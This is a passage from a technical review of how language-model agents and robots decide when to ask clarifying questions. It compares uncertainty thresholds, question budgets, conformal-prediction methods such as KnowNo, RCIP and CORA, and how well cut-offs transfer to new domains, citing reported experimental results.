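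CLAM's trivia questions were fairly easy to classify. A "she" or "this ocean" with nothing to refer to shows that something is missing, whereas a reader may need to know the facts to notice an ambiguity in AmbigQA. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested CLAM's trivia prompt on AmbigQA and on SituatedQA, whose ambiguous questions lack a date or place. With three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the prompt classified between 48% and 60% of the questions correctly, where guessing would get 50%. They used the model's True or False answer directly, so a tuned threshold might have done better. They also tested a different score, using the cut-off of 0.5 recommended by its inventors, and it classified between 54% and 62% correctly.

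No threshold can make a weak enough score useful. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, asked three open models directly whether a question was ambiguous and used the probability of "yes" as the score. On two sets of text questions, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.55. Unlike CLAM's prompt, theirs was a single direct question, so this doesn't replicate CLAM, but it suggests that tuning a threshold on the models' raw judgement would help little.

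Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, got more encouraging results from larger models. They asked ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to label AmbigQA questions as ambiguous or not. Most recognized 60–80% of the ambiguous questions but also labeled many clear ones ambiguous. GPT-4 labeled about 90% of the clear questions correctly, but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones. A yes-or-no prompt therefore has a built-in threshold that varies by model. When the same models had to answer the questions instead of labeling them, even the model that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The gap that CLAM tried to close therefore persisted in models two or three years newer, although all ten are now well behind the best models.

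### INTENT-SIM

Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, argue that ambiguity alone is a poor reason to ask. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but it almost never does. Their method, INTENT-SIM, tries to measure how widely the user's likely intentions spread:

1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. It then plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness.
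3. A smaller language model puts two answers in the same group if either one implies the other.
4. The uncertainty score is the entropy over the groups.

One INTENT-SIM example is the question "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?" The model asks whether this means awards won or nominations. If 80% of the simulated users say awards won and 20% say nominations, the entropy is about 0.50. In a translation example, 60% take "trunk" to mean the back of a car and 40% a storage chest, which gives an entropy of 0.67.

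INTENT-SIM samples guesses about what the user meant rather than final answers, so its score doesn't rise just because the model is unsure of a fact, such as how many Grammys Houston won. But if the model's clarifying question misses the real ambiguity, the simulated users may all agree, and the score will be low even though the user's question is ambiguous.

Zhang and Choi tested the method on AmbigQA, English-to-French translation, and natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They ranked the test cases by uncertainty and allowed questions on the most uncertain 10%, 20% or 30%. This percentage is the *budget*. For each of these cases, the model received a clarifying question and a matching answer that GPT-3.5 had written with access to the possible readings. This setup isolates the decision of when to ask, but it makes asking look more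 useful than it would be with the model's own questions.

The AUROC in the next table measures how well a score picks out the cases in which clarification improves the result. The alternatives to INTENT-SIM were the probability of the answer, answer entropy, and the model's own judgement of whether it needed a follow-up question. The last three columns show INTENT-SIM's gain within each budget as a share of the gain from clarifying every case. Choosing cases at random would achieve 10%, 20% and 30% of that gain on average.

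| Task and model | AUROC, INTENT-SIM | AUROC, best alternative | Gain at 10% | Gain at 20% | Gain at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, GPT-3 | 0.512 | 0.547 | 13% | 21% | 24% |
| Inference, Llama 2 7B | 0.531 | 0.477 | 24% | 24% | 15% |
| Inference, Llama 2 13B | 0.544 | 0.526 | 14% | 23% | 32% |
| Questions, GPT-3 | 0.628 | 0.625 | 17% | 29% | 49% |
| Questions, Llama 2 7B | 0.501 | 0.532 | 6% | 19% | 26% |
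| Questions, Llama 2 13B | 0.570 | 0.552 | 11% | 17% | 37% |

INTENT-SIM had the highest AUROC in four of the six settings, but the margins were small. Its best result, on questions with GPT-3, was 0.003 above answer entropy, and the two methods had identical gains at all three budgets. In several settings, INTENT-SIM did no better than random choice.

Asking more questions didn't always improve accuracy. On the inference task, the smaller Llama model's accuracy fell from 44.3% to 43.1% when the budget rose from 20% to 30%, because the model sometimes did worse with a clarification than without one. A higher AUROC also didn't always mean larger gains. On translation, asking the model whether it needed a follow-up had the worst AUROC, 0.371, but the largest gains at budgets of 20% and 30%, because AUROC depends on the whole ranking and a budget uses only the top of it.

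*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) later tested INTENT-SIM as a baseline on newer models, including GPT-5.5. It counts a question as ambiguous for a model only if the model knows at least two of its valid answers. For example, "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has different answers for the 1967 and 2016 films, but it is not ambiguous for a model that knows only one of them. By this standard, most of the baselines were close to random. This test is harder than the original because all its questions are ambiguous, and a method must identify which ones are ambiguous to the model. Tang and colleagues propose counting the answers a model can reliably reproduce and asking for clarification if there are two or more. Their method still needs a cut-off for what counts as reliable.

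### A budget is a percentile

A budget of 10% is a threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores. It depends only on the scores' order, so it still works when models use different ranges. The two example models from earlier ranked requests perfectly but on different ranges. If half the requests were underspecified, a budget of 50% would make both models ask about exactly those requests. A designer can switch from probabilities to their logarithms without retuning.

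Zhang and Choi could rank all their test cases before spending the budget, but an agent gets its requests one at a time, so it has to estimate the 90th percentile of uncertainty from past requests. This takes much less work than tuning for accuracy because the past requests don't need labels. But if the agent keeps the estimate fixed, it has an ordinary threshold again, which can go out of date when the model or the requests change. If it keeps updating the estimate, it will go on asking about 10% of requests however clear they become.

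A fixed budget can also lead to too few or too many questions, depending on the share of ambiguous requests. Out of 1,000 requests, a 10% budget allows 100 questions. If 500 requests are ambiguous, at least 400 of them get no question, and if only 20 are, at least 80 questions are needless. Ties can waste questions too, because the entropy is zero whenever all ten simulated users agree. If 95% of requests score zero, half of a 10% budget goes to requests picked arbitrarily. Ranking by uncertainty also doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be.

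Someone therefore still has to choose the budget. Zhang and Choi suggest asking more when the stakes are high and less when the user is in a hurry, but recommend no particular value. Any choice implies a judgment about how many extra questions one more right answer is worth. In their GPT-3 question-answering test, raising the budget from 20% to 30% lifted accuracy from 56.1% to 57.0%. That is ten more questions per hundred cases for 0.9 more right answers, or about 11 questions per additional right answer. A designer who picks 30% over 20% is treating a right answer as worth at least 11 questions.

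Other systems limit the length of the exchange instead of the share of requests. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains an agent to question users before it researches a topic, allows at most nine rounds of clarification, a number chosen by experiment. *CLAIM* (2026) uses uncertainty to build training examples that teach the model when to ask. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) object to both fixed thresholds and fixed budgets in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, because neither accounts for the cost of a question or how much the answer would improve the result. Their agent lets the user set the cost of a question directly.

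## KnowNo: a robot whose threshold is set from labelled examples

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. The user chooses a success rate, such as 85%, and the program finds a threshold that achieves it, however many questions that takes. INTENT-SIM's budget instead fixes how often an agent asks and lets the success rate vary.

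In their main example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave". There are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal, and the metal one could start a fire. KnowNo then works as follows:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave". The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
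2. The model gets the list as a multiple-choice question. The program reads the probability that it gives to each letter from A to E.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose from the remaining options. If the right one isn't there, the person stops the robot.

The multiple-choice format removes a bias against long options. Multiplying token probabilities gives longer options lower scores, so KnowNo instead scores the letter that labels each option, which is a single token. Like CLAM, KnowNo needs access to token probabilities, but its method for setting the cut-off works with any numerical score.

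### Conformal prediction

That method is conformal prediction. It needs a calibration set, which here consists of requests like those the robot will receive, each labelled with the right option. For each example, the program computes a *nonconformity score*, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. With *N* examples and an allowed failure rate of ε, it sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

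⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is *q*, the cut-off is 1 − *q*.

Suppose there are nine examples:

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Nonconformity score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

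For a success rate of 80%, ε is 0.2 and the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score is 0.70, so the cut-off is 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain, so the robot asks. For a success rate of 70%, the program would use the seventh score, 0.55, so the cut-off would be 0.45. The robot would then put the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking.

This works because a new request from the same source as the nine examples has a nonconformity score that is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. The score therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. In that case, the right option has a probability of at least 0.30 and stays on the list.

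This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated or even sensible. A poor model gives many right options low probabilities, which lowers the cut-off and leaves more options on the list. The guarantee still holds, but the robot asks the user more questions.

The calibration set has to be large enough for the chosen success rate. With nine examples and a target of 95%, the formula gives position 10, but there are only nine scores. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024), which extends KnowNo to teams of robots, states that the position must not exceed *N*, the number of examples. This requires at least 19 examples for 95% and 99 for 99%.

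Ren and colleagues used 400 labelled examples. With ε = 0.15, the basic formula gives 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so the program would take the 341st smallest score. With this formula, however, the 85% is an average over all the calibration sets someone might have collected. A set that happens to contain easy examples gives too high a cut-off, and for nearly half of all possible sets the true rate would fall below 85%, usually by a percentage point or two.

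They therefore used a stricter rule, under which 99% of possible calibration sets give a rate of at least 85%. If the program takes the score in position *k*, the true rate varies between calibration sets according to a Beta distribution with parameters *k* and *N* + 1 − *k*. The rule picks the smallest *k* for which the first percentile of this distribution is at least 0.85. For 400 examples, that is the 357th score. The average rate is then 357/401, or about 89%, so the robot asks more questions under the stricter rule.

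### Tasks with several steps

An 85% guarantee on each step doesn't guarantee 85% success on a task with several steps. If errors were independent, a robot that got each step right 85% of the time would complete a three-step task without error only about 61% of the time (0.85³).

KnowNo instead treats the whole task as one example and scores it by the step where the model gave the right action the lowest probability. If the right actions had probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the task's nonconformity score is 1 minus 0.4, or 0.6. The program finds the cut-off as before and applies it at every step. If a task's lowest probability reaches the cut-off, the right action is on the list at every step, so the guarantee covers the whole task even though the robot sees only one step at a time. Long tasks have more chances to contain a low probability, which lowers the cut-off and makes the robot ask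 more often at every step.

Each step in the calibration set assumes that the earlier steps went right. This assumption is harmless because a task counts as failed after the first mistake, so later mistakes don't add to the number of failed tasks.

Some requests have several acceptable answers. For "Bring me a cola", either Coke or Pepsi will do. In such cases, KnowNo calibrates on the acceptable option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the robot can bring a Coke without asking which drink the user wants.

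### The experiments

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table. Ren and colleagues tested three kinds of vague instruction separately, each with its own calibration examples and a target of 85%. KnowNo stayed closer to the target overall than the alternatives did, but its help rate, the share of cases in which it asked, varied widely:

| What was vague | Example | Help rate | Help rate with sentence probabilities |
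|---|---|---|---|
| The object | "Receptacle" for a bowl | 18% | 32% |
| The position | "Next to" for "in front of" | 69% | 82% |
| The number | "A few blocks" | 79% | 100% |

The last column shows the results with the probabilities of whole sentences in place of the letter probabilities. Conformal prediction can be applied to either score, but the sentence probabilities were the worse score and led to more questions.

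The main baseline, Simple Set, adds options from most to least likely until their total probability passes the target. Suppose the options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. Simple Set with a target of 75% would keep two options and ask, although the second is unlikely. KnowNo with a cut-off of 0.30 would keep only the first option and act.

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with Simple Set on real robots. One robot sorted three toy foods according to a person's tastes, which its prompt described only partly. The other fetched objects and put things away in an office kitchen. To make the comparison fair, they first searched in simulation for the ε at which Simple Set planned as successfully as KnowNo.

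| | KnowNo | Simple Set | Never ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sorting food** | | | |
| ε | 0.25 | 0.42 | – |
| Correct plans | 76% | 76% | 41% |
| Steps with a question | 58% | 72% | 0% |
| Trials with a question | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| **Office kitchen** | | | |
| ε | 0.15 | 0.24 | – |
| Correct plans | 87% | 87% | 62% |
| Trials with a question | 67% | 81% | 0% |

An ε of 0.42 should mean a success rate of 58%, but Simple Set achieved 76%. Its ε therefore had to be tuned like any other threshold, and with ε left at 0.25 it asked at 87% of the sorting steps. KnowNo's success rate roughly matched the rate its ε implied. KnowNo also asked substantially fewer questions per step, but there were only 50 sorting trials per method, and it finished only four of them without asking anything.

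The guarantee covers the success rate with help included, so it only loosely limits how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone. In the kitchen, 13% of plans were wrong and the robot acted without asking in 33% of trials. If all the errors fell in those trials, it was wrong in 39% of them. In one example, the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer", with two sodas on the counter and two drawers. Putting the Coke in the top drawer was the only option that passed the cut-off, so KnowNo didn't ask. The person did mean that, but Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the person had meant the middle drawer, the robot would have used the wrong one without asking.

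The guarantee also covers only the plan, not its execution. The kitchen robot's arm and controller carried out about 86% of the actions successfully, so the robot completed only 76% of tasks, below the target of 85%.

Changing the model affected the help rate far more than the success rate. When GPT-3.5 replaced Google's PaLM-2L, 87% of the kitchen plans were still correct, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the letters D and E over A and B regardless of what the options were, and KnowNo compensated by asking for help more often.

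### What the user still has to choose and pay for

KnowNo replaces an arbitrary cut-off with a success rate, which is easier to understand. Someone still has to choose it, and the choice can change the number of questions a great deal. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small language model to need less help under this kind of threshold. Its missions took place in a simulated grid world, with instructions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key". They then tried four targets:

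| Target | Missions completed correctly | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 97.0% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 97.6% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 99.0% | 13.3% |

Raising the target success rate from 85% to 96% increased actual success by two percentage points, and the robot asked thirteen times as many questions. At the lower targets, actual success was far above the target, perhaps because the planner still took the most probable action when none reached the cut-off. A user who wanted 96% success and set the target to 96% would have had to answer many more questions than necessary, so even a target with a clear meaning can benefit from tuning.

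Training reduced how often the model needed help, and most of the reduction came from ordinary fine-tuning. At a target of 95%, the original model needed help at every step. Fine-tuning on 4,000 missions reduced this to 12.7% of steps, and adding a penalty for keeping more than one option reduced it to 9.7%.

A single success rate also gives every error the same weight. If the model assigns a high probability to the metal bowl and only that option passes the cut-off, the robot microwaves metal, which counts as one failure, the same as moving the wrong toy block. A threshold based on how harmful each error is would differ between the two tasks, but KnowNo applies the same cut-off to both if they share a calibration set.

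Labelling 400 examples took Ren and colleagues about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for multi-step tasks, or roughly 14 and 36 seconds per example. That is quick, but they had generated the scenes and instructions from their own templates and knew what each imaginary person wanted. They suggest that a household robot could collect examples by interacting with its owner, who would state their true intentions, but few owners would want to do this 400 times. The work may also need repeating for a new model, because the labels refer to options that the old model wrote.

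### Adding risk

*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) describes RCIP, a method that lets the user set two limits, one on errors and one on the help rate. RCIP tries 2,000 cut-offs in combination with five "temperatures", which make the model's probabilities more or less even. Using 400 labelled examples, it keeps only the combinations that pass a statistical test for both limits. If the limits are too strict, no combination passes, and the designer learns that this robot can't meet both.

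Like AskWise, RCIP asks only when the possible readings call for different actions, so a robot doesn't need to find out whether a bin is for "vegetables" or "produce" before adding a carrot.

In a simulated hallway where two vehicles had to avoid each other, RCIP asked for help in 27% of trials and KnowNo in 58%, with nearly equal success. The gap was smaller on real robot arms, where RCIP asked in 87% of trials and KnowNo in 98% in one sorting task, and 85% and 93% in another. Part of RCIP's advantage comes from tuning more settings than KnowNo does, but this tuning is automatic. Collecting the calibration data on hardware took about 8 hours. RCIP can count some mistakes as worse than others, although the limits in these experiments counted every wrong action equally.

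Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, count only harmful actions. CORA supervises an agent that operates a phone, where a wrong tap might send money or reveal a private photo. A trained model gives each proposed tap or text entry a risk score from 0 to 1. The user sets a harm budget α, and the program finds the highest risk threshold for which

(harmful actions executed in the calibration set + 1) / (*N* + 1) ≤ α.

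With 400 labelled actions and α = 0.01, the threshold can let through at most three of the harmful ones. When a new action scores above the threshold, a second model decides whether to ask the user for confirmation, have the agent reconsider, or abort. The agent therefore doesn't have to ask the user about every blocked action.

Feng and colleagues describe a budget of 0.01 as limiting harm to 1% of autonomous actions, but their formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the agent didn't execute. If CORA blocked half of the proposals, 2% of the executed actions could be harmful without exceeding the budget. The formula also gives a small payment to the wrong person the same weight as a large one.

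Giving each kind of error its own weight would address that. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) combines conformal prediction with the cost of a human review and the human's own error rate to derive when a decision should be handed over. It also calibrates each class of cases separately. A robot could calibrate separately for dangerous and harmless requests, but a 99% guarantee for the dangerous ones would require at least 99 labelled examples of them.

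*Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) uses rules instead of conformal prediction. The rules are applied before a home robot's planner and determine whether the robot should execute, clarify or reject an instruction. They need no training, but a designer can tune them on a small validation set, which brings back the tuning that KnowNo was meant to remove.

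### When conditions change

All these guarantees assume that new requests come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Ren and colleagues drew their test requests and calibration examples from the same templates, while AmbiK, a later benchmark of kitchen instructions, tested KnowNo on requests outside those templates. For robots in long-term use, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists several reasons to refit a threshold: changes in the environment, changes in the operator's behavior, worn hardware and drifting sensors. Even if the requests stay the same, changing the settings a language model runs with can alter the scores enough to invalidate the calibration, according to *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026).

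A threshold can still work after the environment changes. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros kept the threshold from their grid world and tested it on 80 missions in a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Their model completed 98.1% of the missions, against a target of 95%, and asked questions at 6% of the steps. But the types of mission stayed the same, and the model had already been above its target in the original grid.

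Wang, He and Kantaros point to one remedy, a robust form of conformal prediction whose guarantee holds for every distribution within a chosen distance of the original. The designer has to choose that distance, and a larger one generally makes the robot ask more questions.

Another option is to give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new requests. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets these weights using a classifier trained to tell calibration prompts from new ones. This needs a batch of new prompts but no labels for them.

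In the nine-example table, suppose the two hardest examples resemble the new requests and get a weight of 3, while the other seven keep a weight of 1. The method also adds a reserve equal to the largest weight, so the total is 7 + 6 + 3 = 16. For a success rate of 80%, the program goes up the list until the weights add up to at least 80% of that total. The first eight examples reach only 10/16, or 62.5%, so it needs the ninth, which brings the sum to 13/16, or about 81%. The cut-off therefore falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and the robot asks more often.

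On multiple-choice exam questions from different subjects, the weighted method kept the right answer on the list more reliably than the standard one, especially when the subjects differed a lot. CORA uses a simpler version based on how often each app appears. If banking apps make up 5% of the calibration actions and 20% of a user's own, each banking example counts four times. The program caps the weights to keep them stable, and someone has to choose the caps.

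If the change can be measured, a program can generate new calibration data instead. *When Environments Shift* (2026) does this for robots that have to avoid moving obstacles. A generative model learns how the obstacles' movement depends on a quantity such as traffic density, and the robot recalibrates on data the model generates for the density it observes.

Reweighting can't make up for situations that are missing from the calibration set. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested a warning system designed to miss 5% of failures, with robots starting in either half of a room. When the calibration data included no starts in the upper half, the miss rate rose as those starts became more common in testing, but it stayed near 5% however common they were if a quarter or half of the calibration runs started there. Reweighting also assumes that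 the right answer to a given prompt stays the same. If a family replaces its plastic bowl with one that isn't safe for the microwave, and the robot still describes it as a "plastic bowl", the old labels are wrong and reweighting can't correct them.

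## Tests in new domains: AmbiK and question answering on unfamiliar data

When an agent moves to a new kind of task, the designer can keep the old cut-off or repeat the tuning on examples of the new task. Whether either works depends on how the scores change. Suppose a shopping agent gives complete requests uncertainty scores between 0.2 and 0.4 and underspecified ones between 0.6 and 0.8, so the designer sets θ to 0.5. The same agent then starts work in a kitchen, where its scores might change in either of these ways:

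| Scores in the kitchen | Complete | Underspecified | With θ = 0.5 | After retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower but still separate | 0.05–0.15 | 0.25–0.40 | Never asks | Asks when it should, with θ = 0.2 |
| Mixed together | 0.3–0.7 | 0.3–0.7 | Asks at random | Still asks at random |

Asking whether a threshold transfers can therefore mean asking whether the same cut-off works on new data, whether the tuning procedure works when someone repeats it on that data, or whether the score still separates underspecified requests from complete ones.

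### KnowNo's procedure on new kitchen tasks

In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) repeated KnowNo's calibration on harder tasks. Their dataset has 1,000 pairs of written instructions for a kitchen robot, each with a list of the objects in the room, about 23 on average. Language models drafted the instructions and people checked them. The two instructions in a pair are nearly identical. For example, in a room with a ceramic mug and a glass one, one instruction is to make coffee and pour it into the ceramic mug, and the other is to pour it into "a mug".

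The missing detail can be of three kinds, and the robot should ask the user about only one of them as a rule:

| Kind | Share of pairs | Example | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 42% | Which mug to use | Ask |
| Common sense | 42.5% | What to toast bread with | Usually work it out |
| Safety | 15.5% | Which plate can go in the microwave | Usually work it out, though a needless question matters less |

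Ivanova and colleagues calibrated KnowNo on 100 examples, half of them complete, with a target success rate of 80%, then tested it on 800 others. In the table below, the cut-off is the lowest probability at which an option stays on the robot's list, and the other columns show the help rate.

| Model | Cut-off | Complete | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
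| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.26 | 58% | 56% | 54% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.17 | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |

Ivanova and colleagues don't say whether the calibrated values are cut-offs or the nonconformity scores that KnowNo uses to compute cut-offs, but only cut-offs fit the help rates. Two options can't both have a probability above 0.5, so a cut-off above 0.5 leaves at most one option on the list. If the calibrated value of 1.00 were a nonconformity score, the cut-off would be 0 and the robot would always ask.

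With the Llama models, the robot asked for clarification on about half of the tasks, whether or not anything was missing. LofreeCP, a method whose score is based on repeated sampling, did no better with GPT-4, which asked questions about 22% of the complete tasks and 18% of the preference tasks. The zeros for KnowNo with the GPT models are harder to interpret, because they depend on where the cut-off ended up, and a lower one might have led to questions about the right tasks.

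Some of the zeros may also come from how AmbiK counts requests for help. In the original KnowNo, the robot also asks when its list is empty, but AmbiK's help rate counts only lists with more than one option. If the cut-off rounds to 1.00, even an option with a probability of 0.98 drops off the list, leaving an empty list that AmbiK counts as not asking.

The calibration procedure produced a robot that never asked for help on AmbiK, but it had worked on KnowNo's own data. When the same researchers ran it with GPT-3.5 on 300 of the original office-kitchen tasks, they got a help rate of 85% and a success rate of 79%. Ren and colleagues had reported a help rate of 86% and a success rate of 87% with an earlier version of GPT-3.5.

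AmbiK's calibration may help to explain this. For a preference task, the calibration labels include every object that the user might have meant. KnowNo calibrates on the acceptable option that the model scores highest, which makes sense only if the user would accept any of the acceptable options. If AmbiK's calibration did the same, a model that gave 0.99 to the glass mug would have looked nearly perfect even when the user wanted the ceramic one, and this would have raised the cut-off.

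The target success rate of 80% was also low enough for a robot to meet without asking about preferences. Half of the calibration examples were underspecified, split evenly among the three kinds, so only about 17% of all examples were preference tasks. A robot could get all of these wrong and everything else right, and still have a success rate of 83%.

The conformal guarantee concerns how often the right option stays on the list. Ivanova and colleagues instead measured *intent coverage*, the share of expected keywords, such as "glass", that appear in the listed options. For KnowNo with GPT-3.5, intent coverage was 28% on complete tasks and 6% on preference tasks. Coverage may be low because the cut-off removed the right action, or because the model described that action in other words or never proposed it. The AmbiK results therefore don't show that the guarantee failed.

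Two baselines with similar prompts also had very different intent coverage with GPT-3.5 on complete tasks, which suggests a problem with the scoring. Both have the model propose a single action. In one, the robot always carries out the action, and intent coverage was 0%. In the other, the model then labels the action certain or uncertain, and intent coverage was 69%.

The paper is also inconsistent about how often the methods could tell the two instructions in a pair apart, which it tested by checking whether the underspecified one produced a longer list of options. According to the text, only LofreeCP did this in at least 10% of pairs, but in the results table KnowNo did so in 16% to 40% of pairs with the four main models. KnowNo's 27% with GPT-3.5 also conflicts with its help rate of zero. By the paper's definition, a pair counts only if the complete instruction leaves at least one option,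 so the underspecified one must leave at least two, and the robot should then have asked for help.

The help rates for the Llama models are therefore the clearest evidence in AmbiK that a score can fail to separate the two kinds of request. All the models are several generations old, so the problem may well be larger or smaller in current ones.

### Keeping the old cut-off

AmbiK recalibrated each method, so it doesn't test whether an old cut-off still works. Most of the research on that question concerns wrong answers rather than missing details. Kamath, Jia and Liang studied when a model should decline to answer in an early example, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They trained a small language model, BERT, on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They tested it on an even mix of SQuAD and one of five other datasets, including news articles and trivia.

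When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the unfamiliar questions. The same model with the same cut-off of 0.6 would therefore give much less accurate answers on the new data.

To correct for this, Kamath and colleagues trained a second program that used the passage length, the answer length and the model's top five probabilities to predict whether an answer was right. Its training examples came from SQuAD and one unfamiliar dataset, and the test used a different unfamiliar dataset. With accuracy held at 80%, the model could answer 56.1% of the questions using the second program's predictions and 48.2% using its own raw probability. Training the second program on SQuAD alone gave 53.7%, so adding examples from one unfamiliar dataset helped with another.

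The researchers chose each cut-off on the test data to get exactly 80% accuracy, so these percentages are useful for comparing the scores. The raw probability did about as well as the new score when the test questions all came from SQuAD or all came from another dataset, but it did worse when a single cut-off was used for both.

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether these scores could identify questions that the passage didn't answer. With cut-offs tuned for that purpose, the trained score was right in 54.0% of cases and the raw probability in 53.1%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the same response. A score that predicts mistakes may therefore be of little use for detecting missing information.

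In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested how well cut-offs set on one dataset work on another. For each of 19 uncertainty scores, they used 500 examples to find the cut-off that would catch a chosen share of wrong answers, such as 80%. They then applied it to 1,000 new examples, measured how far the share it caught was from the target, and averaged this error over all targets from 0 to 100%. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, on trivia questions from TriviaQA for the kinds of score that clarification triggers often use.

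| Score and model | Cut-off from TriviaQA | Cut-off from search questions | Cut-off from school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, Llama-3-8B | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Token probability, GPT-4o-mini | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| P(True), Llama-3-8B | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| P(True), GPT-4o-mini | 12.3 | 16.3 | 20.0 |
| Verbalized confidence, Llama-3-8B | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |
| Verbalized confidence, GPT-4o-mini | 8.4 | 13.1 | 14.2 |
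| Answer entropy, Llama-3-8B | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Answer entropy, GPT-4o-mini | 6.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 |

Answer entropy was one of only four scores whose error stayed below 10 points in every setting. P(True) did well with Llama on familiar data but badly when a cut-off chosen on mathematics was applied to trivia. Verbalized confidence was inaccurate even on familiar data, perhaps because models tend to give a few round numbers, which leaves few cut-offs to choose from. LARS, a small model trained on labelled answers to questions that included both trivia and mathematics, still had the largest error, 39.5 points, when Bakman and colleagues applied GPT-4o-mini's trivia cut-off to mathematics.

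This measure covers only the wrong answers a cut-off catches. The share of right answers it flags can also change, and an agent that used the cut-off to decide when to ask for clarification would ask a needless question for each of those false alarms.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that cut-offs performed substantially worse when moved to a different scoring method than when moved to a different dataset.

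Some apparent failures of transfer come from the way researchers measure success. *HalluScan* (2026) tuned cut-offs for the best F1 at detecting false answers in one domain, then applied them to others. False answers made up 93% of its scientific domain and 2.5% of its commonsense domain. Cut-offs from domains with many errors had an F1 of 0.82–0.85 on other such domains, but only 0.06 on commonsense questions. A detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.96 in the scientific domain and 0.05 in the commonsense one, so much of this gap would appear even if the scores contained no information. The commonsense domain also had only five false answers among its 200 examples, too few to show much about how well the scores work there.

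Transfer between datasets sometimes works. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a classifier on a model's internal activity to predict whether its attempt at a mathematics problem would succeed. When trained on school problems and tested on olympiad problems, the classifier performed almost as well as one trained on olympiad problems. The loss in performance was only slightly larger in the reverse direction. But both datasets are mathematics, and comparing classifiers at equal abstention rates tests how well they rank attempts more than whether the old cut-off still stops the intended share of them.

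### The cost of recalibrating

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) compares cut-offs carried over from another dataset with cut-offs set on the new one. Its method, related to conformal prediction, looks for the most permissive cut-off that keeps errors to at most 10% of the questions the model answers, with 95% confidence. Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.8% of the questions in ARC, a science test, with a cut-off from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam, and 69.5% with a cut-off from ARC. The other two models got more than half of MMLU-Pro wrong, so no useful cut-off met the error limit there, and they answered no ARC questions with cut-offs from MMLU-Pro.

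A cut-off set on hard questions is therefore safe but wasteful on easy ones. When the cut-off is set on easier questions and used on harder ones, the model makes too many errors. Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen3-4B on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, then tested it on sets in which half the questions were hard. It exceeded the error limit in 47% of trials. They had defined "hard" by the model's own uncertainty, which exaggerates the effect, but it still exceeded the limit in 31% of trials when they used another model's uncertainty instead.

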